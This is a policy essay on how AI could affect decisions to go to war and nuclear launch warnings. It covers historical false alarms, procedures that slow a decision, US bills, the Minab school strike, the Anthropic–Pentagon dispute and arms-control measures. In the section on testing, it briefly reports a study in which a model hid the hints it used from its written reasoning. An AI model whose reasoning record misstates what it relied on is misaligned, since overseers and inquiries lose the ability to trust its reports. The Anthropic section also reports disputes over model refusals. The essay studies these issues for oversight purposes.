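| Missile flight, launch to impact | Under 30 minutes | Amoroso and colleagues |
| Flight from a submarine near the American coast | 6 to 8 minutes | Reagan |
| Warning crews' first assessment | 3 minutes | Blair |
| President's decision | 6 minutes | Reagan |
| From the president's order to launch | 5 minutes for missiles in silos, 15 for those on submarines | Blair |

If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, assessing the warning and launching missiles from silos take 8 of those minutes. The other 22 must cover the first detection, the conference call and the briefing, as well as the decision itself, and the missiles must be clear of their silos before the warheads land. If the incoming missile comes from a submarine close to the coast, assessment and launch alone could take up its entire flight time. These figures are rough and apply to the United States. Other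 nuclear states publish less about their procedures, and a missile between neighbours such as India and Pakistan could arrive in under ten minutes.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from warning satellites. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts that his screen indicated five incoming missiles.

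In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The ground radars showed nothing, although at first any missiles would have been below their horizon. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he was not certain and later put the odds at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

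Petrov had no authority to launch. His report was one input to a decision made by people far above him, who might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he said. His judgement was sound and may have mattered enormously, but nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

*AI In The Line Of Fire* cites this case and two other false alarms, in 1979 and 1995, as evidence that human judgement is irreplaceable. Three good outcomes are too few to show that. If people judged such alarms correctly only 80 per cent of the time, they would still get three in a row right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent). The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to compile the list. People in the same armed forces also made a terrible mistake that month when, on 1 September 1983, Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner that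 had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

The 1979 alarm is even weaker evidence for relying on human intuition. Someone had loaded a training scenario into the American warning computers, which displayed a huge Soviet attack. Officers found the error by checking the satellites and radars directly. A written procedure could require that check, and software could carry it out. Petrov's reasoning about how many missiles the Americans would fire is harder to automate, but it could have been wrong, since a real attack might open with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

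### A person at the launch, software in the warning

Several nuclear states have pledged to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* accepts that governments are unlikely to hand the decision to machines, but argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation.

In 1983, Petrov's best reason for doubting the warning was that it showed only five missiles. If it had shown 500, he would have had the same authority but lost that reason. A modern system that combined several sensors might also hide an odd detail or attach a confidence of 97 per cent to its warning. The president would still decide, but the attack would look much more convincing. Erskine and Miller warn that a leader in this position may do little more than endorse outputs that he can neither understand nor check.

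AI might also make it easier to approve a nuclear launch. Erskine fears that leaders will shift responsibility for a war onto a machine. Similarly, RSIS (2025) expects AI support to ease the pressure on whoever launches a nuclear weapon, and so probably to lower the threshold for launch. This too is conjecture, but a pledge about who gives the order does not address the concern.

Some proposals keep AI out of launch decisions but use it in the stages before them. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but wants the US Department of War to use large language models to understand how a crisis might escalate. That use needs as much scrutiny as the launch decision, because the models' choices in simulated crises depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

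### Fear and the first strike

AI can also make nuclear war more likely even when it is not used in nuclear launch or warning systems. According to the announcement of his talk in Australian National University's *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), the political scientist Benjamin Zala argues that AI's risks can be understood only alongside the spread of strategic non-nuclear weapons. These include accurate conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, which can threaten a rival's nuclear forces without a nuclear explosion.

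AI could give states a reason to attack early even if it has no part in their launch orders. Suppose a state has 100 mobile nuclear missiles (all the numbers are invented). Its rival can find and destroy 30 of them with conventional weapons and shoot down 20 more in flight. The other 50 would get through, so the rival is deterred. If AI then helps the rival search satellite images and find 85 of the missiles, only 15 would survive a first strike, fewer than the 20 the rival's defences can stop. The rival might then believe that it could strike first and escape retaliation, and the weaker state might conclude that it has to launch early or lose its missiles.

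Erskine and Miller think that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future, but that uncertainty about this could be destabilising. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that non-nuclear weapons that can cripple a rival's ability to retaliate may create incentives to strike first. These weapons also make an attacker's intentions harder to judge. An attack on a satellite might be meant to hinder conventional forces, but if the satellite also warns of nuclear attack, its owner may think a nuclear strike is next.

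Wheeler and Holmes use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for leaders' recognition of an adversary's fear and their own part in causing it. In their brief for Erskine's report, they suggest that AI could find patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* adds that AI offers an unemotional view and could help untangle an adversary's motives.

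In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. A system that compared the dates of the exercise and the alert could have shown Western leaders that the alert might be a response to their own exercise. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were, which suggests that this would have been hard to determine with software at the time.

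Recognising fear also doesn't guarantee restraint. A frightened state is more likely to strike first, so a leader who learns that his adversary is afraid could either offer reassurance or attack before the adversary does. Wheeler and Holmes seem aware of this, since they want AI to support direct communication and trust between leaders, and warn that relying on it too much could depersonalise diplomacy.

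Their argument and Zala's are more compatible than they first appear. If a state's missiles are vulnerable, its fear is justified, and an adversary's sympathy won't make the missiles safer. But an adversary's leader who understands the fear has a reason to change what causes it, for instance by moving conventional missiles out of range. That takes days or weeks. In the half-hour after a warning, an adviser on empathy could do little except urge the leader to call the other capital.

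### Whether AI warning buys time

Chatham House hopes that AI warning could give leaders longer to decide. In the American timeline, AI would most directly speed up the assessment, which Blair estimates takes about three minutes. Even instant analysis would therefore save only about three minutes, though that would still help a president who has six minutes to decide.

Leaders would spend some of the time saved checking the AI's output. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why leaders could not simply accept it: a good average record does not show that a particular warning is correct, AI systems make perceptual errors that people would easily avoid, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. With software that saves three minutes, a leader gains a minute if checking takes two minutes longer than it did with the old system, but loses one if it takes four minutes longer. No published measurement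 shows which is more likely. In a 2024 game about a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations.

Software also can't shorten some delays. The best check on a satellite alarm is radar, which works differently, but radar can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon.

AI would help more if it could quickly show that an alarm was false. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway, and an aide brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. A program with little or no AI could have ended the scare almost at once by matching the radar track to the announcement. Officers could have checked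 its answer in seconds by reading the announcement.

Watching for preparations on the ground might give hours of warning rather than minutes. But leaders would again have to guess at intentions, and they could use the hours to strike first.

Leaders gain the most time when they don't have to respond before the missiles land. A state whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate can wait to see whether the warning was real. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the less reason they have to take risks with AI in nuclear systems. Zala therefore wants researchers to prioritise uses such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack. Using AI to help submarines stay hidden could give a leader hours to check an alarm, while faster warning gives three minutes at most. The leader would lose those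 hours if a rival used AI to find the submarines.

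## Procedures that slow a decision inside government

Extra hours to check an alarm help only if officials use them to check it. Deliberative friction means steps intended to slow or test a decision, such as a second analysis, a legal review or a required vote. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" for everything that makes simple things difficult in war, and armies have usually tried to get rid of it. Gândul's *AI nu a fost responsabil pentru atacul asupra școlii din Iran* ("AI was not responsible for the attack on the school in Iran") summarises a Guardian analysis of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The analysis defends friction, arguing that it is where people form judgements and that removing it can turn an error into a catastrophe.

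### What each procedure is for

A required pause is meant to keep leaders from using the time AI saves to act sooner. The rule might forbid them to order a first strike within 24 hours of the first assessment, unless two named ministers sign a waiver and give their reasons. Forces could still go on alert and defend themselves. The drawbacks are that targets may move and that a rival who knows the rule also knows how long he is safe. Ministers could defeat the rule by signing the waiver every time, or by deciding in the first hour and waiting out the 24 hours.

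Labels are meant to prevent mistakes like the one with the Chinese ship, where readers took a chatbot's finding for an analyst's. A good label would state which passages a model wrote, which sources it used and how old the newest data is, and would stay attached when somebody summarised the report. In October 2024 a White House framework on AI in national security barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning readers. The word "solely" creates a large loophole, because an analyst who rewrites one paragraph can say that the report has a human author. Labels take little effort to add, though they can reveal secret sources. Readers also stop noticing warnings that appear on everything. A 2006 review of drug-safety alerts found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them.

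Independent confirmation catches errors that everyone would otherwise repeat. A second team receives the raw data and reaches its own conclusion before reading the first team's. The second team also needs at least one source of a different kind, such as an informant or an inspector, because two systems that use the same data also produce the same false alarms. This process takes hours and exposes secret sources to more people. It becomes a formality if both teams use the same commercial model, or if the second team is short of time and simply agrees with the first.

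An assigned dissenter is supposed to break up premature agreement. The dissenter needs the same papers as everyone else, a place on the agenda before the decision, and the right to a written answer. The role takes up a capable official's time, and colleagues may get used to the dissenter's objections. George Ball, an American under-secretary of state, argued against escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965 and became known as the resident devil's advocate. After hearing his arguments, his colleagues felt that they had considered the alternatives, and they went ahead with escalation.

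Including waiting among the options keeps leaders from having to choose only between attacks. One team should work only on waiting, with as many people as the strike planners have. It should set out what the government would do in the meantime, what evidence would change the decision, and when leaders would meet again. This takes staff away from preparing for an enemy attack that may be coming. Officials have also long known how to offer a president several options when only one is acceptable. Henry Kissinger joked that they liked to present nuclear war, surrender and the present policy, which left the president to choose the present policy.

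In a legal review, lawyers assess whether force is necessary and whether the threat is imminent. They need time to examine the evidence and its weaknesses, and an overcautious lawyer could obstruct a lawful defence. A cabinet may also learn little from the review. On 7 March 2003 the British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised Tony Blair in a long opinion that the safest legal course was to secure a further UN resolution on Iraq. Ten days later the cabinet saw only a short statement that the war would be lawful.

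Requiring legislative approval makes leaders defend their case to people who had no part in preparing it. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against the government's motion on military action in Syria, and David Cameron dropped the plan. A debate takes days and gives up the advantage of surprise, and its quality depends on the evidence members receive. In August 1964 Congress authorised force in Vietnam, with two dissenting votes in the Senate and none in the House, after reports of a second attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack almost certainly never happened.

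A decision log records which models officials used, every question they asked, every answer they received, and which options they rejected. It would expose an aide who asked a model the same question five times and passed on only the answer he liked. But the log would also be valuable to foreign spies, and officials who expect strangers to read their words may discuss the decision where it isn't logged. In the Signal chat about strikes on Yemen, one participant had set some messages to disappear after a week.

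Reviewers later use the log to judge whether the decision was sound. The review is also meant to influence leaders beforehand, because they know their decision will be examined. Britain's Iraq inquiry reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion and long after Blair had left office. A first report within 90 days would deter leaders more, though a government can make even that worthless by picking friendly reviewers. Reviewers should also examine near misses such as the Chinese ship, which are easy to forget because nobody died.

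### Forty-eight hours and twenty minutes

In an invented example, state A's warning software reports that its neighbour B has moved 40 missile launchers out of their base, and estimates a 70 per cent chance of an attack. A's air force says that in 48 hours the launchers will be too widely scattered for a strike to destroy them. The last column of the table shows what would be left of each step if B's missiles looked ready to fire and A had 20 minutes.

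| Hour | What A's government does | With 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The alert reaches ministers with a label: one satellite pass, read by a model, with no intercepted messages | Works if the software adds the label automatically |
| 1–3 | The cabinet tells air defences to shoot down anything fired at A, and starts a 24-hour pause on any first strike | The pause is impossible, but defensive orders work if the cabinet approved them earlier |
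| 3–14 | A second agency studies the raw images and its own radio intercepts. It confirms the launchers but finds that B has left the reload missiles in storage | An automatic comparison with a different kind of sensor |
| 6–18 | One team plans a strike and another plans for waiting | A menu written in peacetime |
| 14–20 | The legal adviser reads both assessments and asks why the deadline is 48 hours | A lawyer on the line can confirm that an order fits rules agreed in advance |
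| 20–24 | The dissenter presents the case that B is holding an exercise | Time for one question, such as what a false alarm would look like |
| 27–36 | A parliamentary committee hears the evidence in private, and parliament prepares to vote on any strike | Only earlier laws that limit what leaders may order |
| 40 | The cabinet decides, and an official closes the log | Automatic recording works |
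| Within 90 days | Reviewers report | Works |

The adviser's question matters most. The air force chose 48 hours because it feared that B would destroy A's aircraft on two crowded airfields, leaving A unable to hit scattered launchers. The team studying the option to wait proposes spreading the aircraft over twelve airfields, and the air force finishes the move by hour 30. B could still do terrible damage, but A could now survive the attack and respond, so it can still defend itself after the launchers scatter. The cabinet keeps its forces on alert, publishes the satellite images and agrees to meet again in two days.

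After these steps, A still does not know what B intends, and B may yet attack. The cabinet has accepted that risk knowingly, and procedure can achieve little more than that. The steps also occupied people who would otherwise have been preparing for war. The five longest add up to 42 hours of work, and A fitted them into 33 only by running some at the same time.

When officials have only 20 minutes to decide, almost all the procedures they can still use are ones prepared beforehand. Labels, sensor comparisons and logs can be automated, and a legislature can set limits years earlier. Steps that require people to think afresh are reduced to a single question or dropped, so most of the deliberation for emergencies this short has to take place in peacetime.

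### Whether delay invites defeat

The main objection to procedures that slow a decision to use force is that a state which waits may be beaten. A rule that guaranteed the delay would then be very hard to defend to the families of the soldiers killed. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for permission to launch an air strike before the attack he expected that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared losing American support. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

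Meir refused to strike first that morning but approved a large call-up of reservists. The official inquiry later criticised the failure to mobilise sooner, which Israel could have done days before without attacking anyone. Procedures that slow decisions should hardly delay immediate defence, which covers mobilising, dispersing aircraft, raising alert levels and shooting down incoming missiles. They should apply mainly to the choice to strike first, which needs time.

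A cabinet can at least estimate the price of a pause. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a feared attack is real. If it is real, there is one chance in ten that it comes during a 24-hour pause. If it is not, there is an even chance that the pause exposes the mistake. Suppose also that the government would otherwise strike at once (the figures are invented):

chance that waiting lets the enemy strike first = 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent

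chance that waiting prevents a needless war = 0.70 × 0.50 = 35 per cent

The pause is worth having unless the extra harm of taking the first blow is about 12 times as bad as starting a needless war. If a real attack would certainly come within the day, the 3 per cent becomes 30 per cent and the balance is nearly even. The objection is therefore strong when an attack is very close and the first blow would be crippling, and weak in most other cases. A state can weaken the objection by making itself less vulnerable, as A did with its aircraft.

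Legislators already distinguish urgent or defensive action from other uses of force. German law requires parliament to approve armed deployments abroad, but lets the government act first when danger is imminent and seek approval afterwards. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would exempt supervised systems that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". In early December 2026, Democrats were seeking to bar funding for offensive operations against Iran while allowing action in self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

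Leaders who want to strike will call the strike defence, as the White House did when it said that Iran was about to launch missiles. A cruder test would depend on where the force lands. Destroying a missile in flight would count as defence, but destroying its launcher on foreign soil before an attack has begun would not, whatever the motive. Some strikes that failed this test would be lawful under more permissive readings of the law of self-defence. Leaders could still order them, but only after the pause.

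### What researchers have tested

No one has run a controlled test of any of these procedures on a government deciding whether to go to war. Some have been tested in experiments with other people and other tasks, and the case for the rest relies on analogy or history.

| Procedure | Closest evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Required pause | People relied less on wrong computer advice when the design made them wait or decide first | Experiment on an everyday task |
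| Labels | West Point cadets gave more weight to advisers described as thoroughly tested | Experiment with future officers |
| Independent confirmation | Two readers find more cancers in breast scans than one | Analogy with medicine |
| Assigned dissenter | Role-played dissent produced fewer original ideas than real dissent | Experiment with small groups |
| Options that include waiting | Wording changes which option people choose, but this doesn't test the remedy | Indirect |
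| Legal review and legislative approval | Cases such as Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2013 | History |
| Decision logs and later review | Airlines learn from confidential reports of near misses | Analogy with aviation |

The evidence on pauses comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a study in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an imperfect AI. Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy officials will probably press to have pauses waived.

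The best evidence that a procedure can become a formality comes from medicine. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that a surgical safety checklist had cut the death rate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals around the world. When Ontario made checklists mandatory province-wide, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant drop in deaths across 101 hospitals, although the hospitals reported using them almost every time. The studies differed in other ways, including Ontario's lower initial death rate. Even so, a cabinet secretary's record that every step was completed does not show that anyone thought about the decision.

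Intelligence practice is a less reliable guide than its long use suggests. Dhami and colleagues (2019) asked practising analysts to use a popular method that scores each piece of evidence against several rival explanations, and found little sign that it reduced bias.

### Testing, training and responsibility

Systems need testing before officials depend on them, and for some tasks that is straightforward. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares that year's Senate bills, reports that an early version of Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require proof that systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained people do. That test would work for identifying tanks, but there is no agreed human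 error rate for judging a neighbouring state's intentions.

A government could test its procedures instead. Airports insert fictional images of weapons into the X-ray scans that staff check, and count how many they catch. An intelligence agency could plant AI-written reports with known mistakes in its exercises and track how far up each one gets before somebody stops it. If 15 out of 20 reached the mock cabinet, officials would know that their procedures had failed to stop most of the flawed reports, which an accuracy score for the software can't measure.

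In their brief for Erskine's policy report, Assaad and Williams recommend a formal risk assessment by trained experts, with a list of events that would trigger a new one. A new model version from the supplier would be an obvious trigger. They also want governments to write down what the software does and what people do, because buyers often misunderstand or exaggerate the software's abilities.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose training commanders and technical staff, as well as operators, to recognise how these systems fail. The technical staff include the integrators who decide what appears on a minister's screen, and these integrators would benefit from rehearsing with the people who will read it. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton have proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon to study in which jobs people lose skills when AI takes over part of the work. As Just Security points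 out, the other bills mostly assume that people will keep the ability to judge.

Buyers also need to know what they have bought. Deeks recommends contract terms that cover a system's limits as well as its data and training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add a duty to declare where nobody can interpret the system, and to provide faithful, readable records of its reasoning. Faithfulness is difficult to ensure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints to the answers and found that, when the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. Records of such reasoning could mislead a later inquiry.

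The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht, another contributor to Erskine's project, addresses what happens when a machine's advice contributes to a wrongful war and nobody feels responsible. Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which a person or institution takes on responsibility for the output of a system that cannot bear any itself, and suggests an AI oversight body as part of the arrangement. In practice, a named official might sign for the warning system's assessment before it reaches the cabinet. This would fill the gap in responsibility that Erskine fears. But the task could fall to someone junior who can neither inspect the model nor refuse to sign, and who then takes the blame for a president's decision to go to war. The proposal is therefore fair only if the person who answers for the system also has the power to switch it off.

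### Rules for weapons and rules for war

Governments have rules on military AI and rules on starting wars, but the two barely overlap. The main American rule on military AI is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that it does not cover decision-support systems. The directive therefore requires a senior review for an armed drone that picks its own targets, but not for a program that advises a general to begin a war. The British defence ministry's 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, covers AI throughout defence, but it binds the ministry and not the cabinet.

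The rules on starting wars also have gaps. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves the operation. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the 60-day limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". No British statute requires a vote in parliament before military action, and Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without one. None of these rules requires a government to disclose whether software shaped its case for war.

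Congress began to close the gap on weapons in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, a way for people to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The office that would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

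The committee drew largely on the Coons–Reed bill, which shows how easily exceptions can weaken such rules. An official may waive an updated legal review for more than a year if a system is needed in a real conflict, which is when the review matters most. Each approval lasts three years and also covers "substantially similar" versions. A language model can change a great deal in that time, although other clauses require testing after changes. The bill also exempts autonomous cyber tools judged to be non-lethal, yet Deeks and colleagues thought automated self-defence was most likely in cyber operations.

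The House version comes closer to the decision to use force. It would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change". The wording includes operational planning, so it would presumably cover the war plans that a president considers. But a Pentagon directive couldn't bind the president or agencies outside the department, such as the CIA.

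A separate House bill comes closest to requiring independent confirmation. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* also calls for procedures to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Both measures would also suit threat assessments, though the bill doesn't apply them there.

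Just Security notes that none of the bills settles how much time or information a reviewer needs. Any of these provisions could still be dropped. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill as unfinished and its future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

### Maven after the Minab strike

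The school strike led to quicker changes, though these concern targets, not the choice to fight. According to the Russian site 72news, Bloomberg reported that US Central Command had added open sources to track where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to the Maven system. AI now also checks more data on what a building is used for. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) describes tighter procedures and greater use of AI to verify intelligence.

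The new sources are probably the more valuable change, because an AI check that relied on the outdated intelligence behind the strike would have repeated the mistake. Some defence officials privately warned Bloomberg that a repeat was still quite likely. Extra data also can't help if commanders ignore warnings, and Just Security cites reports that they bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If those reports are right, a better rule would stop the process until a named officer had dealt with the warning in writing.

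The role of the software is still in dispute. Earlier accounts blamed people, but Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a person can approve a bad recommendation. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Governments that use similar databases to judge whether a neighbour is preparing for war have reason to want it published.

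### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also slow a decision by refusing to allow certain uses of its product. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a formal decision dated 3 March 2026. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and contracted with OpenAI.

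Anthropic challenged two designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which was made under a different statute, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the contract allowed.

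That fear has some basis. A government in a crisis doesn't want its analysis software to refuse a question, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. But 17 former national security officials told the court in October that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". In their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also said that the Pentagon announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards.

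Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban on Claude in Pentagon work remains in force until the court does so.

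Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have kept Claude out of a decision to start a war. An analyst could respect both and still ask Claude whether a neighbour was about to attack, or which strike would work best. The ruling may matter more because it gives suppliers a reason to tell customers less about where their models refuse or fail. The court counted Claude's past refusals as evidence of risk, even though Anthropic had since resolved them. Officials who rely on a model to judge a threat need to know about such refusals and failures. A supplier's terms are a weak safeguard because a government can replace the supplier, whereas a legal duty to disclose a system's limits would apply to whichever company won the contract.

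## Agreements and warning channels between states

A government that promises to wait 24 hours before a first strike takes a bigger risk if its rival has promised nothing. In the invented example where two states could each stay slow or speed up, both sped up and had 8 minutes to think instead of 12. An agreement could restore the 12 minutes, but either state could then cheat by secretly speeding up, which would give it 18 minutes and leave the other with 2.

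The temptation to cheat depends on how quickly the other side would find out. Suppose both states care about their average thinking time over the next ten years, and both go back to 8 minutes once one catches the other cheating. For a state that cheats for *d* years before its rival notices:

average thinking time = (18 × d + 8 × (10 − d)) ÷ 10 minutes

This exceeds 12 only if *d* is more than 4, so even slow, imperfect inspections could sustain the agreement. They would not deter a government that expects to fight next spring, because it needs the advantage only once.

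The two states would have the most time to decide, 18 minutes each, if the agreement limited only fast-striking forces and let both keep their analysis software. Missiles and aircraft are also much easier to count than software. But platforms such as Maven combine analysis with strike orders, so a limit on missiles near a border would slow an attack without removing all the speed that software adds.

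### Five ways to gain time

Four of the five measures below are older than military AI, so there is some record of how they work.

| Measure | How it gains time | What a rival could verify | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders can ask before they act | That the line works, by exchanging test messages | That someone with authority will answer truthfully |
| Incident notification | Ministers hear the explanation before they choose a response | That the event happened, and when the notice came | That it was an accident |
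| Limits on alert levels | Forces need hours to attack instead of minutes | Where ships, bombers and mobile launchers are | Software settings, and the readiness of missiles inside silos |
| Advance notice of exercises | Analysts know what a troop movement is supposed to be | Dates and troop numbers, using satellites or observers | That the exercise is not cover for an attack |
| No attack on an AI warning alone | Officials must find another source first | Published orders and training | What leaders rely on in a crisis |

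Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the leaders had taken half a day to arrive. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

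A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They must also report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war, a duty that would fit a false alarm from AI well. India and Pakistan's 2005 agreement was narrower. It required notice of planned ballistic missile tests, so it did not cover the unarmed cruise missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. Pakistan did not retaliate, but an automated system programmed to strike the launcher would have fired long before India explained.

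Limits on alert levels differ most in how easily a rival can verify them. In 1991 President Bush took American bombers off alert and Mikhail Gorbachev responded in kind, and each side could see by satellite that the other's bombers were unarmed. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but neither side could verify this, and crews could retarget the missiles within minutes. A promise to keep a warship's automatic-fire mode switched off would be as hard to verify as the 1994 agreement. A rival could much more easily verify a promise to keep the ship 50 kilometres from a disputed strait, which would also do more to prevent an accident.

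The Vienna Document is the model for agreements on military exercises. It applies to military activities in Europe, including Russia west of the Urals, and in the former Soviet states of Central Asia. It requires 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, and observers at the larger ones. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the forces on Ukraine's border, and Russia did not answer. A government that was only holding an exercise would have had good reason to reply, so the silence was some evidence of Russia's intentions, though the document did not prevent the invasion. Notices also have to reach the people who monitor the warning systems, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 did not. States could now send notices in a form that warning software reads automatically, but an attacker could then use a false notice to suppress a warning.

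The fifth measure would forbid a first strike unless officials had information from at least one source that no AI model had processed. This measure depends less than the others on a rival's behaviour, because a state that attacks on a false alarm starts a needless war whatever rules its rival follows. A state that expects to lose its missiles if it waits would find the rule hardest to keep. The rival itself could supply this information. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would monitor warning data from both countries together. The centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

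### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises about military AI since 2022, none of them legally binding. The broadest came out of a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first summit took place in The Hague in February 2023, and 51 countries signed a US-led Political Declaration that November. Erskine and Miller read the declaration as dealing only with weapons, and note that it refers to international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight.

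That reading seems too narrow. In the declaration, states also agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, including but not limited to weapons, and that staff should learn to guard against automation bias. Software that advises a cabinet to attack would surely count as high-consequence, but the declaration does not mention the decision to go to war. An American draft from February 2023 contained a pledge of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left it out.

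The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, dealt more directly with the decision to go to war. According to Erskine and Miller, 61 states supported its "Blueprint for Action", which covers intelligence and command as well as operations. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and refers to the UN Charter. It also calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this to the warnings and advice a leader receives, as well as the order to launch.

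Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma in which they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik, a Senegalese news site.

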